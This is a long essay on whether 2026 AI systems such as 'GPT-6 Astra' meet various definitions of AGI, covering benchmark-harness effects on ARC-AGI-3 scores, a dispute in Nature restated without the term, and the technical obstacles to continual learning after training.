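ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. With it, Astra received all the information it needed to solve each game, but could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. Switching to the adapter raised the score more than increasing reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention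 to this gap.

The choice of harness also made the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol look larger than it was. OpenAI's launch page compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which Sol had scored with the official harness. According to the technology site The Decoder, that harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI knew that this mattered, because five weeks earlier its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had credited Sol's improvement to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With the official harness for both models, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

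OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model alone. ARC Prize replies that comparisons between companies are fair only if every model plays under the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, so Astra fails AGI(learning) in the table. Anyone who thinks the adapter is part of Astra would have to call the result "untested", because Astra would have passed the games but not shown that it can learn everything else.

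Burnell and colleagues side with OpenAI on the general point. They recommend testing the whole system because companies often don't disclose its parts and people will use it as a whole. But they acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, since a history quiz no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving human participants the same tools.

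Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses reproduces the conditions of its human players. The humans had no scratchpad, whereas the standard harness lets Astra keep notes. But the humans also remembered their thoughts between moves, and the adapter comes closer to that condition. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as answers to two different questions, which is the subscript gambit again. Two people who argue about whether Astra "really" solved ARC-AGI-3 may find that they agree once each says which harness they mean. Agreeing on terms would not settle whether Astra would need a specially made harness for every new job, which is an empirical question.

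Later models have not closed the gap. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to figures the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published in November. The harness can therefore change which company appears to be ahead.

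"The system" can also be ambiguous about which model it refers to. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. The AGI Society pointed out that an internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, while Astra had formalised and checked it. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what OpenAI can do than of what Astra can do.

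### Why the definitions used to seem interchangeable

For decades nobody had to choose between these definitions, because every AI system failed all of them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but it could only play chess, so it wasn't AGI whether the term meant doing most jobs or learning like a person.

The abilities also tend to go together in people. Psychologists have found that those who do well on one set of mental tests usually do well on others. An employer who hires a lawyer for her knowledge of the law can safely assume that she will remember her clients next week. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine's test score doesn't support the same assumptions. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Because Astra's performance is so uneven, whether it qualifies as AGI depends heavily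 on which abilities a definition counts.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares progress towards AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone setting out from New York can call the destination "the Bay Area" for days without causing confusion, because the routes to San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are the same for most of the way. Near the end, the driver has to choose between them. A passenger who wanted to go to Oakland may then say they have arrived while one who wanted to go to San Jose says they haven't, and both can be right.

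The comparison explains why people who once seemed to agree might now disagree about Astra, but it may make the remaining distance look too small. Oakland and San Jose are less than an hour apart, while nobody knows how far AGI(breadth) is from AGI(work). The passengers' argument also doesn't show that they are nearly there, because it might have started when one of them mistook Sacramento for Oakland.

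Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, draws the opposite conclusion, that AGI has not arrived, because the disagreement would have disappeared if AI had crossed the threshold. But if there are several thresholds, people could keep disagreeing until a system has crossed them all. The disagreement therefore shows at most that Astra has not crossed every threshold.

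The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and she considers AGI little more than a good marketing slogan. She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

Gopnik may be right that no mind can be best at everything, but none of the five definitions requires that. AGI(profile) requires only what educated adults can already do, and AGI(tasks) requires eight items on a list. If "general intelligence" does not name a single quantity, that is a reason to stop using one word for five conditions, but it doesn't show that the conditions are meaningless. Psychologists have a technical notion of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI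 researchers have largely ignored it. But that notion is based on how scores correlate across many people, so it doesn't provide a threshold for a single machine.

Aguilera Briones takes a more moderate view. He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which competent speakers never stop arguing about because people use them to evaluate things as well as describe them. He predicts only that evidence about what AI can do will not end the argument by itself, and he doesn't insist that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. His view fits the events of September better than the claim of incoherence does, because people could easily say what would count as success on each test but disagreed about whether success deserved to be called AGI.

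However, labelling the definitions won't settle every row of the table. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI was here, Marcus responded within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). His complaints about Astra suggest that he might still reject the verdict "met" for AGI(breadth), even if he accepted the definition for the sake of argument. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he predicted that Astra would have trouble with open-ended tasks and do best where someone can verify the answer.

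Some of that trouble would not count against AGI(breadth), which covers only tasks with measurable results. Nobody could score Astra's advice about a family quarrel, for example. But updating customer records is a measurable information task that people do every day. If Astra often got it wrong, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to explain how many such failures a system can have and still be competent at "pretty much any" task of that kind.

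## Restating the disagreement without the term AGI

Many people who argue about AGI have no exact definition of it to label, so they need Chalmers's method of elimination instead. The method is well suited to a dispute that began in February 2026, when four academics claimed in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence and several critics replied in print.

### The claim in *Nature* and the replies

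In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance in those domains). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the commentary at length, they admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But they think we can recognise clear cases without one, since people obviously have general intelligence and pocket calculators obviously don't.

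Chen and colleagues rely on three tiers of evidence rather than a single test, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They believe that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

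The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, published in *Nature* and in a longer version on Marcus's website, is the strongest for this purpose because it lists things the models cannot do, and others can check whether the list is right.

Both sides have to give up "AGI", "general intelligence", "intelligent" and "human-level". "Human-level" is particularly unhelpful for systems whose abilities are so uneven. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* may be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) similarly argues against placing AI on a single line from less to more intelligent, because it is likely to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others.

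The restatement must also avoid the word "cognitive." Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, points out that people often use "cognitive tasks" to mean tasks that require intelligence, which would make the definition circular. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body, and cite Stephen Hawking as someone whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that these views are consistent only if controlling a body is not a cognitive task, and he thinks it is one.

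The critics' favourite phrase, "statistical approximation", causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues could accept it if it means only that a model learned statistical patterns from text, since one of them, Leon Bergen, told Johnson that models learn about the world through processes unlike human learning. But if the phrase means that the model is therefore not intelligent, it depends on the word "intelligent", which the restatement is supposed to avoid.

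### Ten sentences that both sides can understand

The following sentences are about the leading models of February 2026. "Not addressed" means that at least one side took no clear position.

| Sentence | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The models do well on hard tests in many subjects. | Accept | Accept | Agreed |
| 2. They do almost as well when a real task differs a little from the tests. | Accept, by implication | Reject | Disputed |
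| 3. They can solve problems that need more than a recombination of known techniques. | Accept, by implication | Doubt | Disputed |
| 4. They sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. | Accept | Accept | Agreed |
| 5. They recognise weak evidence about as well as people do. | No position | Reject | Not addressed |
| 6. They keep and build on what they learn while working. | No position | No position | Not addressed |
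| 7. They do not pursue lasting goals of their own. | Accept | Accept | Agreed |
| 8. They can finish a long project without a person to set it up, check it and correct it. | No position | Reject | Not addressed |
| 9. They can reliably do most of the tasks in an ordinary job. | No position | Reject | Not addressed |
| 10. Institutions should give them less authority than their test scores suggest. | No position | Accept | Not addressed |

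The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues grant that the models score well on benchmarks, are fluent across domains and have even correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. On sentence 7, Chen and colleagues write, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted". The critics make nearly the same observation when they say that the models lack persistent goals, but they treat it as a serious shortcoming. Chen and colleagues instead compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

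They disagree about the world most clearly over sentence 2. The critics say that companies train models on material resembling the tests, and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only modestly. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. Colleagues would be suspicious of a doctor who could diagnose a patient without the relevant scan, but not after someone reworded the notes. Chen and colleagues make no numerical claim about such cases, but Chen told Johnson that the models display "the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought". That would be hard to maintain if small changes regularly made them fail.

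On sentence 3, Chen and colleagues reject the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The critics reply that the models solved open problems by rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. They add that some of these problems, from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, may have stayed open because few people had worked on them.

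That second point was reasonable in February, but it does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had worked on that problem for generations before OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had produced a proposed solution. The critics could still say that the proof recombined known techniques, but much human mathematics does that too, so they would need to explain what else they require. In the meantime, both sides can ask whether a model solves problems that specialists have tried hard and failed to solve. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, at least one model has done so.

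Sentences 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint about false statements by noting that people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, objects that the models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have evidence of one such difference from an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway.

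This matters to anyone who uses the answers. If a colleague makes ten mistakes but marks eight of them as guesses, you know what to check. Pointing out that humans make mistakes doesn't answer this objection.

Sentence 6 is about continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after training. Neither side takes it up. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention open-ended learning as part of what AGI originally meant, but leave it out of their list of the models' present limitations. Chen and colleagues discuss only how fast learning happens and how much data it takes. They complain, for example, that industry leaders demand instant learning, which nobody expects of a person. People do, however, expect a new colleague to know more after several months on the job.

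In sentence 8, the critics claim that the models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct errors. Chen and colleagues say that coding agents can draft features and fix bugs automatically once a user has started them. They don't say whether an agent can do this for ten minutes or for a week, so both statements could be true.

The critics support their view of sentence 9 with 2023 studies that concluded AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. They also cite a report that only a minority of firms were earning meaningful returns from AI, and an economist's estimate that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 studies are too old to show what models could do in 2026, and the productivity figure is a prediction. Chen and colleagues set this kind of evidence aside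 because they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not part of what it is.

The critics favour caution on sentence 10 because they expect people who overestimate the models to give them too much trust and authority. Chen and colleagues think increasing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent, although they don't think greater autonomy makes the models more intelligent. Two people could therefore support the same safety rule while disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived.

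### Agüera y Arcas against Bach and Goertzel

A second dispute is partly about the word "general". In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language," by which he means that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Two early AGI researchers, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, think that even today's systems fall short of AGI.

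Agüera y Arcas separates how many kinds of task a system can attempt from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one kind of task. The first large language models can be described without the word "general" by saying that they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks and that they did most of them badly. Agüera y Arcas accepts both claims, and neither Bach nor Goertzel disputes them in Musser's article. If someone refused to call such a system general because it performed so poorly, the disagreement would be about the word.

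Goertzel has little reason to take that position, since he calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He and Bach have other objections, which still apply when the word "general" is removed.

Bach objects to how the models learn. He says a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. This is a higher standard than AGI(learning), which requires a system to learn only as efficiently as people do. Agüera y Arcas could agree that the models have read vastly more than any person and still call them general. So he and Bach may disagree only about whether the word "general" requires efficient learning.

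Chen and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by arguing that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one. That is true as long as both keep playing chess. But if an employer needs someone to learn an unfamiliar game by Friday, the faster learner is the safer choice. Freschi instead objects that the gap between the few examples a baby needs and the billions a model needs is too large to be just a difference in speed. She takes it as a sign that babies recognise patterns and models do not.

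"Learning efficiency" can mean how much data a model needs in training or how much experience it needs to master something new afterwards. Bach is right that training takes far more text than anyone could read. But Astra's efficient play in ARC Prize's games, at least with the harness that preserved its reasoning, suggests that a model that needs this much training data can still learn some new things quickly. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could investigate how far this extends beyond games.

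Goertzel told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself. Most people can't do anything in AI research that Goertzel can't, so this last point doesn't show that Astra falls short of people. Astra may lack a creative spark, but the phrase is too vague to test. Goertzel could instead ask whether experts who don't know the source prefer Astra's research ideas to those of good human researchers. If he expected them to prefer the human ideas and Agüera y Arcas expected them to prefer Astra's, the two would have a substantive dispute.

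Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel do seem to disagree about where broad ability comes from. Agüera y Arcas argues that a model cannot predict the next word well without acquiring a great deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering language leads to other abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or compose music, but he thinks language models have no such clean division. Goertzel, quoted in TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, says enlarging current systems will not be enough. He wants fundamental innovations, including a way for a system to keep learning. The article describes GPT-5 Pro as frozen from the moment of its release.

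### Sorting the residual questions

Four kinds of question remain when people stop using the term "AGI". Some are about present facts, and experiments could answer them now. Others are forecasts, which can only be checked later. Causal claims are about why something happens, and people can disagree about them even with the same data. Value judgements are about what people should do.

| Residual question | Kind | Whose verdict might change? |
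|---|---|---|
| Reliability: do the models perform well outside tests, and can they tell when they might be wrong? | Present fact | Chen and colleagues'; also the critics', if autonomy were settled too |
| Autonomy: how much can they do without a person directing and correcting them? | Present fact | The critics', if reliability were settled too |
| Continual learning: can they keep and build on what they learn at work? | Present fact | Goertzel's, if creativity were settled too |
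| Learning efficiency: how much data and experience do they need? | Present fact | Bach's |
| Creativity: can they produce ideas as original as those of good researchers? | Present fact | Goertzel's, if continual learning were settled too |
| Will larger versions of current models acquire the missing abilities? | Forecast | Nobody's verdict on today's models |
| Economic impact: how much will AI raise output? | Forecast | Nobody's in these two disputes |
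| Economic impact: have most firms gained little because the models are limited? | Causal claim | Nobody's directly |
| Does mastering language bring other abilities with it? | Causal claim | Nobody's directly |
| Which decisions should people leave to the models? | Value judgement | Nobody's |

The last column is an inference from what these people have written, since none of them has said exactly what would change their mind. It shows that even reliability is not a clean double crux in the *Nature* dispute. If Chen and colleagues became convinced that the models regularly fail outside tests, they should give up their claim, because their own definition requires depth. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also require autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, so perfect reliability would remove only one of their objections.

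Suppose the models turned out to be completely reliable but still did nothing until asked. Chen and colleagues would say that general intelligence had arrived and the critics would say that it had not, even though they agreed about everything the models did. Their remaining dispute would be verbal. If the models turned out to be unreliable, both sides should say that general intelligence had not arrived, and the dispute would end. The current dispute is therefore partly verbal, and finding out how reliable the models are would settle the factual part.

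Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively, and thinks the comparison with the Oracle does little to rebut this. His idea makes the autonomy question more than a matter of definition, because we can test, without using the term AGI, whether a system that never sets its own goals also does worse at the work people give it. An assistant who is asked to book a flight and notices that the passport has expired has set a small goal that nobody mentioned. If models often miss such things, their lack of autonomy also makes them less competent, and Chen and colleagues would have a reason to care about it.

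Continual learning is among the main remaining questions, although neither side in *Nature* discusses it. It matters to Goertzel and affects the other questions. A system that cannot retain a correction is less reliable because it may repeat the same mistake, and less autonomous because someone has to keep supervising it.

Economic impact, also on the list, is a related dispute rather than a crux for Chen and colleagues, who say that profitability doesn't define intelligence, and for the critics, who object to defining AGI in economic terms. The critics still use weak returns as evidence that the models are inflexible, so they need to rule out slow adoption by firms as the explanation. For anyone who prefers AGI(work), the main question is whether the models can outperform people at most paid work, although people may still disagree about how much economic growth would prove it.

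Marcus's reaction to Astra shows why it is worth checking whether the issue a person stresses most would change their mind about AGI. He has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI with symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of how things work that a program can reason with. When ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact logical shorthand, Marcus called this extraordinarily vindicating but did not conclude that AGI had arrived. He evidently doesn't think world models are enough for AGI, though he may think they are necessary.

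Chen and colleagues also discuss world models, but their definition is less demanding, requiring only that a system can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system might make such predictions without writing down any rules, so "world model" is another term to ban if the two sides start arguing about it.

No answer to these questions would change Feser's mind. He thinks that computers are designed only to simulate intelligence, much as a stage magician only simulates magic, and that better performance just makes the simulation more convincing. Vannacci's position in *AI and the human mind* (2026) is less fixed. He would accept that a system was AGI given evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. But it is hard to imagine such evidence about a machine that people built, however well it performed. Both men disagree with Chen and colleagues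 about what performance can prove, so answering the questions about performance would not settle their disagreement.

The value judgement in the last row would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed about the facts. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accepts that language models are often useful and says the word "AGI" seems to him only a choice of category. He is content to judge a coding model by whether its code runs, but he doubts that this standard suits the case of a lonely person who feels consoled by a chatbot while becoming more isolated. Researchers could measure the isolation, but that would not settle whether an hour of comfort was worth it.

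## Whether systems can keep learning after training

Whether AI systems are capable of continual learning is one of the main questions left when people stop saying "AGI", but "continual learning" is ambiguous too. For example, a new receptionist at a dental practice writes down on her first day that one patient can only come on Fridays. Over the next few months she gets better at guessing which appointments will overrun, though she couldn't explain how she does it. She also learns quickly, so her manager has to show her the billing system only once. Someone who asks whether an AI system can keep learning may have any of these abilities in mind.

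### Three abilities with one name

Many chatbots already save short notes about a user and reread them in later conversations, but the model itself stays the same. Updating a model's weights from use is more like the receptionist's improving judgement, because experience changes the numbers that produce every answer. Researchers call the ability to learn from little experience *sample efficiency*.

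A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A chatbot may have an excellent memory feature even though its weights never change. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, updates its weights from use, but it learns from more than 400 million requests a day rather than from little experience. A model may learn to solve a new kind of puzzle from two examples, then need the same examples again the next day.

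In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel defines continual learning narrowly, as deployment changing a model's weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a post on the researcher's blog Infinite Faculty, defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. One reader commented that learning within a conversation, stored memories and changes to the weights are all forms of it. Patel and this reader could disagree about whether a chatbot that keeps good notes "has continual learning" while agreeing about everything the chatbot does.

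Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), would rather drop the word "continual" from "continual learning". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that all learning is continual and that the field is weird for needing a special term. Brockman called it a detail whether a system's memory is in its weights or in its notes. He would be right if notes could do everything that changes to the weights can do, and whether they can is a factual question about the systems.

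### Why a model stops learning

A company trains a language model by adjusting its weights as it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The company then usually fixes the weights and gives every customer the same model. The model can still learn during a conversation, because it can use anything in its *context window*, the text it can consider at once. If you explain your filing system, it can follow your rules for the rest of the session. A new session starts from the same weights, so you have to explain the system again unless the software has saved a note about it.

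Keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of computer memory. Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, which needs 320 kilobytes for each token of context. At that rate, a session of about 440,000 tokens takes up more memory than the model's weights. Training compresses experience far more. Patel calculates that the weights hold less than a tenth of a bit per token of training data, about 35 million times less than the context uses per token.

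The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while people use it. But a neural network that learns a new task can lose the ability to do old ones, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights contribute to many skills, so a change that improves a model's handling of insurance forms might make its French worse. Developers usually avoid this by mixing different kinds of material during training. According to one theory, the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing a new memory quickly and the cortex then learning it gradually, in between other experiences.

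Earlier learning can also make later learning harder, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. Developers face a trade-off between stability and plasticity, because larger changes to the weights let a model learn more but put its old skills at greater risk.

Companies have partial remedies. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they mix old training data with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. They also replace the whole model every few months with a newly trained one.

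It is unclear how serious forgetting is in the largest models. Infinite Faculty argues that scale has made it much milder. Companies already train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. In experiments with images, wider networks forgot less, partly because different tasks changed different weights. A network that seems to have forgotten a task has often kept most of what it needs, and can recover the skill if researchers retrain only its final layers. Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Both could be right, since a larger model has more skills to lose. But staged training shows only that models can keep their skills through a few large, carefully planned changes, while a model that learned at work would go through many small, unplanned ones.

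### Would a long memory be enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that a model has to change its weights on the job. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that training gives a model far wider knowledge than any employee has, so it has less to learn. It can then learn the rest in context, which he described as a slightly weaker and more short-term form of human learning on the job. He said a million tokens could take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this combination might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there.

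Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context. He said that customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

Patel replied that programmers are unusual because the code records so much of what they need to know. His own video editors spend six months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei thought a model could learn this by studying earlier interviews, the edit history and online comments, and by asking the staff questions. So they disagree about how much of an editor's knowledge can be recovered from records. One could test this by giving a newly hired human editor the same records and seeing how much of the six months they save.

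The records also have to fit in the model's context window. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of full-time work would then come to roughly two million words, not vastly more than the million tokens Amodei mentioned. Video takes about a million tokens an hour, so a three-hour interview would overfill that window before the model had seen any of the editor's previous work. The model could read transcripts instead, but they wouldn't show Amodei scratching his head, his own example of something an editor might cut.

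Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. He suggested that models may do worse with long contexts because companies train them on shorter ones. Patel later took this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it.

Patel doesn't think a system can build up skills by leaving itself notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. Dan Biderman, who co-founded a company that works on this problem, is less dismissive of notes in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. He says people should never give up sticky notes, but they also return to work the next day with new intuitions about where to look.

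Words can't convey how to play the saxophone, but they can explain much office work. A podcast editor can follow a note such as "Never cut the guest's pauses." Patel's podcast provides an example, although it comes from a sponsor's advertisement. The September ad described how his team gives an AI agent called Grok Bot a file of his preferences, which the agent uses to suggest edits and choose clips for him to review.

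Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still said in November that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He has kept this complaint even though the models have improved somewhat. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, he gave them five out of ten for short language tasks, and by February he gave them perhaps seven for picking clips. The higher score doesn't contradict his November remark, because choosing clips is only part of an editor's job. Both times he scored the models, he objected that he could not help them get better at the job, as he could with a person.

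### Putting experience into the weights

Patel's June essay discusses a possible solution called *on-policy self-distillation*. Suppose a model has worked with you for a week and has the whole week in its context. A copy without that context attempts one of your tasks. At each step, the original also predicts the next token, and training moves the copy's prediction towards the original's. Eventually the copy should behave as if it remembered the week. Nobody has to mark the finished work, and the copy gets guidance on every token. Patel expected this method to disturb the model's other knowledge less than ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. He imagined that by the end of 2027 users might give an AI a thumbs up on Friday and have it absorb what it had learned that week.

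In September, Patel (2026) discussed such ideas with three model developers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. Charlie O'Neill runs model training at Baseten, which hosts models for businesses.

O'Neill's experience counts against Patel's proposal. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, reports O'Neill's warning that models begin to lose earlier general abilities after several hundred small updates. He said this happens with on-policy distillation as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. How soon it would matter depends on how many users the model learns from. At one update a week, a model with a single user would take about two years to reach a hundred updates, while a model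 that made a separate update for each of its users could reach a hundred in minutes.

O'Neill added that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves old skills better but also adds little new knowledge. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* helps explain why it adds so little. If a model answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and gets no reward, it learns that the answer was wrong, but not whether it made an arithmetic error or did the operations in the wrong order.

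Experimental evidence supports the first part. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) adapted language models to new tasks with both methods and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. They attribute this to training on the model's own outputs instead of on examples from elsewhere. On-policy distillation also uses the model's own outputs, so it should share some of this advantage. O'Neill could still be right, because a little forgetting at each update could add up to a lot over several hundred updates.

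In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan explores a way to combine the two kinds of learning. A model that can identify its task from context might be able to change only the weights that matter for that task.

Millidge attributed the problem to the trade-off between stability and plasticity. If a company keeps training the same base model, he said, the gains eventually level off, which is why companies train a new one. The three researchers expected the interval between new versions to shrink from a few months to a week, a day and finally an hour, and would then consider continual learning solved. Someone else might say that hourly retraining is a substitute for continual learning. That disagreement would be verbal, but it would still be worth asking whether each new version retains what the previous one learned from a particular office.

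Some products already learn from use fairly quickly. Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests all train it to predict which edits programmers will accept. O'Neill described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Every five hours, the company tests an updated version on an internal benchmark, releases it if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't. A company can therefore keep updating a model from use, but in both cases everybody's experience contributes to the same skill. As of June, Patel had not seen any model that learned different things for different users.

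In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) regard continual learning as essentially solved for a fixed task such as summarising documents, because a company can collect thousands of examples and retrain when the documents change. They explain that learning a job the way an individual employee does is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything the employee will have to do, and the employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it for years.

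O'Neill and Partridge also borrow an argument from Millidge. Suppose one part of a network uses a signal for danger, and another part has learned to respond to it. If the first part changes its signal while learning something else, the second part will no longer respond to danger. Brains may avoid this by fixing the signals after childhood, which limits what adults can learn easily. O'Neill and Partridge infer that continual learning gets harder the more a model knows. They expect thousands of specialised models, with another model selecting which one to use. Baseten sells the infrastructure for that, so they have a stake in the forecast. If they are right, breadth and continual learning would be hard to combine in one model, and people would again have to decide whether a collection of models counts as one system.

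Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed reject this pessimism. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method he helped develop.

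The big world hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that any amount of training could prepare a model for how one particular office will work next spring. But it doesn't show that the model's weights have to change, since the office could update the model's notes instead. O'Neill warned about the methods companies use now, so his warning doesn't show that Sutton's proposed solution would fail. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Building it would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

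### How much experience a model needs

Patel thinks sample efficiency and continual learning are closely connected, because one workplace doesn't produce much data. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, a gap of close to a millionfold. He also notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

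*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the usual objection that those hours of practice come after many years of learning about the physical world. Patel replies that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data than the teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice. Others say that evolution has already done much of the training. Patel answers that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to contain anything like the weights of a leading model.

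Patel doesn't expect larger models to close the gap either. A standard formula predicts a model's error by adding a fixed minimum, a term that shrinks as the model gets larger, and a term that shrinks as it gets more data. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the term for size. Using the constants from a well-known study, Patel finds that such a model would still need about a tenth as much data to do equally well, which is a tiny saving compared with a gap of thousands or millions of times.

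All these figures are about training. Patel accepts that models learn far more efficiently within a session, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

It isn't always clear what counts as experience. Patel describes EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had played for two hours. For every step it takes in the real game, it simulates dozens more. Whether it learns from less experience than the novice depends on whether the simulated steps count as experience. He speculates that future models might rehearse for a job this way, but a law firm is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

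Infinite Faculty focuses more on how well learning accumulates. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts usually learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on vast numbers of tasks without becoming as quick at new subjects as one might expect, and there is no general method for carrying what they learn in one context into the next.

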